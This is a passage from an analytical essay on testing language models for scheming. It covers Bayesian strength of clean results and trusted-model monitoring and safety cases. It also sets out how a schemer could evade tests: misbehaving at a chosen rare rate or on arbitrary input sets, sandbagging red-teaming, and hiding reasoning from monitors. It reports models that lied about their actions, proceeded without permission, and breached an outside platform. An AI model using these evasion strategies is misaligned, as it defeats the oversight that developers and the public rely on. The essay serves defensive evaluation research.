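The puzzles also suited automation because each had a definite solution that the website could check, so a program could keep trying until it succeeded. Even so, on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times as fast as automation when they succeeded. Treutlein and colleagues' audit had no such check to show that a transcript proved sabotage, and the person's contribution was decisive.

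How much a person adds also depends on their expertise. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions (2026)* found that experts gave an AI assistant more technical detail and got better results, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. But of 15 professional red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters (2025)*, 11 had high expectations of automated tools but had decided not to rely on those available.

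None of these studies measured how often people, machines or teams produce goal-divergent situations. Researchers could measure this by building pairs of practice models that behave alike on a shared record but have different goals. Each person, machine or team being tested would see the record and have the same amount of time to find a situation in which the two models act differently. The researchers would need many pairs, since a person can't attempt the same pair twice, and some of the models would have to be more capable than those being tested.

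### Goals that nobody on the team has considered

If people supply the hypotheses, the machine may look only for goals they already suspect. In the sabotage experiment, one of Petri's scores was for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic, so someone had thought of that goal before the audit began. Petrova and Burden built their scenarios around 37 behaviours drawn from incident reports, red-teaming experience and AI safety research. They acknowledge that these may miss failures that emerge only in real use or that require expertise they lack.

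The wording of instructions can affect what an automated search finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks. They kept the attacking model and its search method the same and varied the instructions, which they adapted from five real exercises. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a very broad or very specific type of harm than when they named one in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, but less often when they included explicit definitions of harm.

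Feffer and colleagues argue that the people who write the instructions limit which harms an exercise can uncover, even when a machine does the rest. This is plausible, but a success rate doesn't directly measure that limit. An attacker could succeed a thousand times in the same way, or fail almost every time but discover one harm that nobody had imagined.

Teams can partly avoid the limit by reversing the usual roles. The searches in *WeirdChat* found behaviours that nobody had planted or predicted, and people could then ask what might explain them. A machine could also propose goals directly and leave people to decide which are worth testing, since people can recognise a good hypothesis they didn't invent. But they may reject the right hypothesis if it depends on an idea they don't understand, and a machine trained on their approval may learn not to suggest such hypotheses.

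### When the target improves and the people don't

People's abilities stay roughly the same from one generation of models to the next. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker, so a team that wants to keep up must improve mainly through better AI members and tools. As those members take over more of the work, the testers have to trust them more, which makes premise 4 relevant again. A person makes the team safer only if they can still notice when the other members are wrong.

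Time is a more immediate limit. Bowman had to rely on Petri's scores to choose which transcripts to read, because reading all 2,100 in two hours would have left about three and a half seconds for each. This worked because Petri scored individual transcripts well and the saboteurs were often blatant. A person who reads only the transcripts a machine selects will never see the ones it has scored as harmless.

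If a target deliberately does slightly worse work, each failure can look like an honest mistake, so a single transcript may not reveal the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors might have to examine average performance over many tasks, but they haven't seen their AI auditors do this effectively. A person could design the comparison, for example by matching tasks that a saboteur would want to spoil with equally difficult tasks that it would have no reason to spoil. If the target succeeded on 75% of the first kind and 80% of the second, the testers would need about 1,100 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An AI system could write and grade these tasks, since there would be too many to do practically by hand.

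## What follows if no divergent situation is found?

The generator's capability matters much more when it finds no bad behaviour than when it finds some. If a target in a staged office copies its own weights to an outside computer and then lies about it, testers have learned something important, even if a very simple program wrote the scenario. Finding none is evidence in the target's favour only if the generator would probably have found bad behaviour if there were any.

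Suppose that testers initially think there is a 20% chance that the target is a schemer, and that only one in a thousand models that aren't schemers would do anything incriminating during the tests. These invented figures illustrate how differently finding incriminating behavior and finding none should change the testers' estimate.

| Share of schemers that the generator catches | Chance of a schemer after a bad result | Chance of a schemer after a clean result |
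|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 11% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 1.2% |

If a generator that misses nine in ten scheming systems does find a divergent situation, testers can still be almost certain that the system is scheming, but finding none barely changes their minds. A much better generator would mainly make the failure to find one stronger evidence that the system isn't scheming.

In practice, bad results are often less clear. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research notes that models make inexplicable mistakes, so a security hole in a model's code may be sabotage or just a mistake. A very aggressive search will find bad behaviour in almost any model. If half of all sound models failed the tests too, a bad result from the best generator in the table would raise the chance that the model is a schemer only from 20% to 32%.

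However, developers can act without proving that a model is scheming or having a theory of its ultimate goals. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

### How strong must a clean result be?

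Shlegeris considers a developer who wants to stop 95% of scheming models while wrongly blocking only 10% of sound ones. With a 20% initial suspicion, this leaves a 1% chance of deploying a schemer (0.20 × 0.05). The strength of a clean result is the ratio

P(clean result | sound model) / P(clean result | schemer)

For this developer the ratio has to be 0.90/0.05 = 18, which Shlegeris rounds to about 20 to 1. A method that is right 90% of the time for both schemers and sound models has a ratio of only 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1. It would leave a 2% chance of deploying a schemer, twice what the developer wanted. Shlegeris thinks clean behavioural tests might provide 2 to 1 but doubts they can provide 10 to 1.

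Reaching 20 to 1 is hard because the chance that a schemer passes must account for every way the tests could fail, including ways nobody has thought of. The target might wait for an input that testers can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, or the generator might have planted signs that the scenarios are tests. Shlegeris also describes a more ordinary strategy for a model that works as a researcher inside an AI company. The model could misbehave only when it has at least a million tokens of context that look like the company two months after the model's release, with new scientific papers, up-to-date software and results from experiments it ran. A tester would have to invent all of this without a mistake. A more capable generator would help with that, so the four-premise argument has some force for this strategy.

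A clean result is also weaker evidence if developers have trained the target on the failures they found earlier. The target may then pass the repeated tests only because it has learned to be careful with machine-written inputs. Shlegeris adds that a developer will find it very hard to commit in advance to a rule for interpreting such messy evidence. People who want to release the model will therefore have a lot of room to reach the conclusion they prefer.

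Tests before release can also miss problems that appear soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

A developer can strengthen a clean result by combining it with other evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, assess four claims from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them: training didn't reward subversion, strong red-teaming doesn't bring it out, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect any reasoning behind it. If the evidence for each claim were worth 2 to 1, and the four pieces of evidence were independent,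 together they would be worth 16 to 1, close to what Shlegeris's developer needs. But they probably aren't independent, because a schemer good enough at hiding its aims could pass the red-teaming, behave well in internal use and keep its reasoning hidden from the monitors.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

A target can also pass because it misbehaves very rarely, even if the generator imagined the right kind of situation and made it convincing.

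Suppose that the target behaves well with some fixed but unknown probability p each time it is used, under the same conditions in tests and in real use. If testers begin by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n good tests the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance of m further good uses is the average of pᵐ over that density, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

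1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 good tests, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1,000,000/1,001,001, or about 99.9%. Testers would need about 19 million good tests to reduce that chance to 5%. Shlegeris thinks a developer can probably test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in use, which is 1,000 inputs for a million uses.

This calculation is pessimistic in that it gives no special weight to the possibility that the target never misbehaves. If testers give that possibility a probability of 80% and spread the other 20% evenly over the values of p, the same 1,000 good tests reduce the chance of a failure in a million uses to about 0.025%. The chance falls this low because most of the failure rates in an even spread are high enough that 1,000 tests would have exposed them.

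But a schemer could choose a failure rate that the tests wouldn't expose. Shlegeris calls this the rare failure strategy. The table shows how well it would work against 1,000 tests followed by a million uses.

| Misbehaves at random once in | Passes 1,000 tests | Fails at least once in a million uses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 36.8% | Over 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 uses | 90.5% | Over 99.9% | 90.5% |
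| 100,000 uses | 99.0% | Over 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 uses | 99.9% | 63.2% | 63.1% |

The target doesn't need to choose its rate of misbehavior very precisely. If it fails an average of once in 100,000 uses, the probability that it passes the tests and later fails is about 0.99. Testers who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the target was such a schemer should still think the chance is 19.8% after 1,000 clean results. Its copies also don't need to agree on when to misbehave, as long as each does so at about the right rate.

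Testers need more trials, or more information from each trial. A more imaginative generator doesn't help, because this target doesn't single out any kind of situation, and more realism doesn't help either, because the target would treat a perfect copy of a real opportunity like the real one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction between finding one failure and estimating how probable failures are.

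The forecasts of rare behaviour by Jones and colleagues get more from each trial, because they use the probability pᵢ that query i will produce a bad answer. If a model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

One study used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. It also found a case in which a fixed budget was better spent on queries from a cheaper, weaker generator than on a tenth as many from a stronger one.

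This could expose a target that in effect rolls a die before each answer, because a tester who can read its output probabilities might see the one-in-100,000 chance directly. But the target could instead misbehave on an arbitrary set of inputs, such as those whose letter count leaves a particular remainder when divided by 100,000. The probability of misbehavior would then be 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others, so a small sample would probably contain only zeros. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same source as real ones, which may stop being true when people find new uses for a model.

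The rare failure strategy doesn't work if the target will have only a few chances to do serious harm. Suppose it will have ten. To have an even chance of taking at least one, it must take each with a probability of about 6.7%. If it treated 1,000 staged opportunities the same way, the chance that it would take none of them would be about 10⁻³⁰. Developers therefore have a good reason to limit the number of dangerous opportunities a model gets, even if they never find a situation in which it would take one.

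### Limiting the damage instead

Developers who can't find a situation that reveals the target's goals may still be able to limit the harm the target could do in one. They then claim that no case could cause unacceptable damage, instead of claiming that they found every bad case. The damage claim can be true even if the target has bad goals, and testers don't have to know what those goals are.

This kind of claim often forms part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the risk into three factors:

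P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable harm, if it schemes)

A search for divergent situations provides evidence about the middle factor. Suppose the three factors are 90%, 20% and 50%, for a total risk of 9%. A clean result worth 2 to 1 reduces the middle factor to about 11% and the total to 5%. If the developer instead limits a schemer's chance of causing unacceptable harm to 1%, the total falls to 0.18%. These numbers are invented too, and Balesni and colleagues warn that real estimates would probably be badly calibrated.

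Balesni and colleagues think that a safety case can't yet rest mainly on evidence that a model has good intentions, because researchers don't agree on whether or how that argument can be made. They would use clean results as additional support for an argument that the model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm, or that the safeguards around it would stop it.

Some of those safeguards can use a weaker *trusted model*, which people are confident isn't plotting against them, either because it is too weak to do so or because they understand it well enough to tell. The trusted model checks what the target does and doesn't have to predict it. If a target that orders drugs for a hospital asks for a hundred times the usual amount of morphine, the trusted model can notice this without having foreseen the situation or knowing why the target wants the morphine.

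Checking the target's actions during real use removes three of the generator's four jobs. Nobody has to think of the rival goals, invent a situation where they lead to different actions or make it convincing, because the situation comes from real use. The remaining job, interpreting the target's behaviour, is easier because the checker has to recognise a dangerous action but not explain it. This also avoids premise 4, the claim that a sufficiently capable generator is as dangerous as the target, because a model can do the checking without being that capable.

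A target that fails once in 100,000 uses will probably still fail about ten times in a million. Whether this matters depends on how much harm one failure can do. The slides for Ziegler and colleagues' work on adversarial training distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic, from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, Ziegler and colleagues aim for good average performance, and people can notice and correct a bad action. Limiting what any one action can do makes a task lower-stakes.

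OpenAI's recent practice follows similar reasoning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) presents safety cases as a goal the company is working towards. It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI states that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what its models can reach and do, with several layers of protection in case one fails.

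Anthropic combined both kinds of evidence in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It relied on monitoring and security as well as audits for dangerous goals. It also judged that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in April. The developer needs this judgement about deception in order to trust a clean audit, and it will be harder to defend for each more capable model.

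Reviewers have broadly accepted these reports but not all of their reasoning. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. METR and an internal Anthropic team had each reviewed an earlier pilot report by the company. Both endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

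### Judging the worst that the target could try

The claim that no case could do enough damage is also about situations nobody has seen. To support it, somebody has to work out the worst the target could attempt and check that the safeguards would hold. This again needs a strong generator, but one that finds ways past the safeguards instead of situations that would reveal a goal.

Balesni and colleagues state explicitly that the red team must be better than the target at defeating the safeguards, because otherwise the red team's failure would be weak evidence that the target would fail too. They know of no reliable way to show that a red team meets this standard, and they aren't sure that any red team could meet it for a sufficiently capable target.

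The red team may still have the advantage for now, because it can try an attack, see why it failed and try again, whereas a target that fails once will probably be caught. The red team can also study security plans that the target has never seen and use tools that the target lacks. A team of people and weaker AI systems could therefore be better at this job than a more capable target working alone.

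The attacker also has an easier job than a generator of goal tests, because it doesn't have to fool anyone about whether the situation is real. Developers can openly ask a model to attack and reward it for succeeding, and they can even use the target itself as the attacker. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

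If those models fail, the developer must again interpret a result that shows no problem. A schemer might deliberately attack badly so that its developers would trust weak safeguards. Balesni and colleagues discuss a proposed remedy, which is to train the model on examples of the best possible performance. If it does well on those, it will have trouble pretending to be incompetent on similar problems. But the examples have to come from something at least as capable as the model is when it tries. Nobody has such examples for a target that is better at attacking than any person or trusted model.

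Misjudging the worst case has already had consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models. It has since extended monitoring to most settings where its frontier models work and has trained those models without live internet access.

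### Why a wider gap weakens the reply

A model that people trust because it is weak has to stay weak. The targets it checks keep improving, so the capability gap grows unless people find other reasons to trust a stronger checker. A small gap may cause little trouble, since the checker can still recognise stolen passwords or deleted backups. If the gap is large enough, the target may be able to do harm through actions that look pointless or even helpful to the checker. Shlegeris thinks the first AI systems with transformative effects probably won't be capable of such subtle attacks, which is a reason to expect checking to work for a while.

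There are signs that the gap already matters. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The newer model also showed more awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Clean results therefore become less reliable while the target's behavior becomes harder to check.

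The limits also make a model less useful, which gives people a reason to loosen them. A model that can't reach the internet, spend money or change important code can do little damage, but people want capable models largely because they could do those things well. OpenAI relies most on isolation during training and gives more weight to alignment as models gain wider access. What the target is aiming at therefore matters again once it has the access that makes it most useful.

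Developers could also try to stop the gap from growing too fast. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safety methods improve. They argued that even a fully aligned system might escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people could understand. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants the requirements for crossing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring becomes harder as capability grows. The proposal would suit developers who use weaker models to check stronger ones, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.
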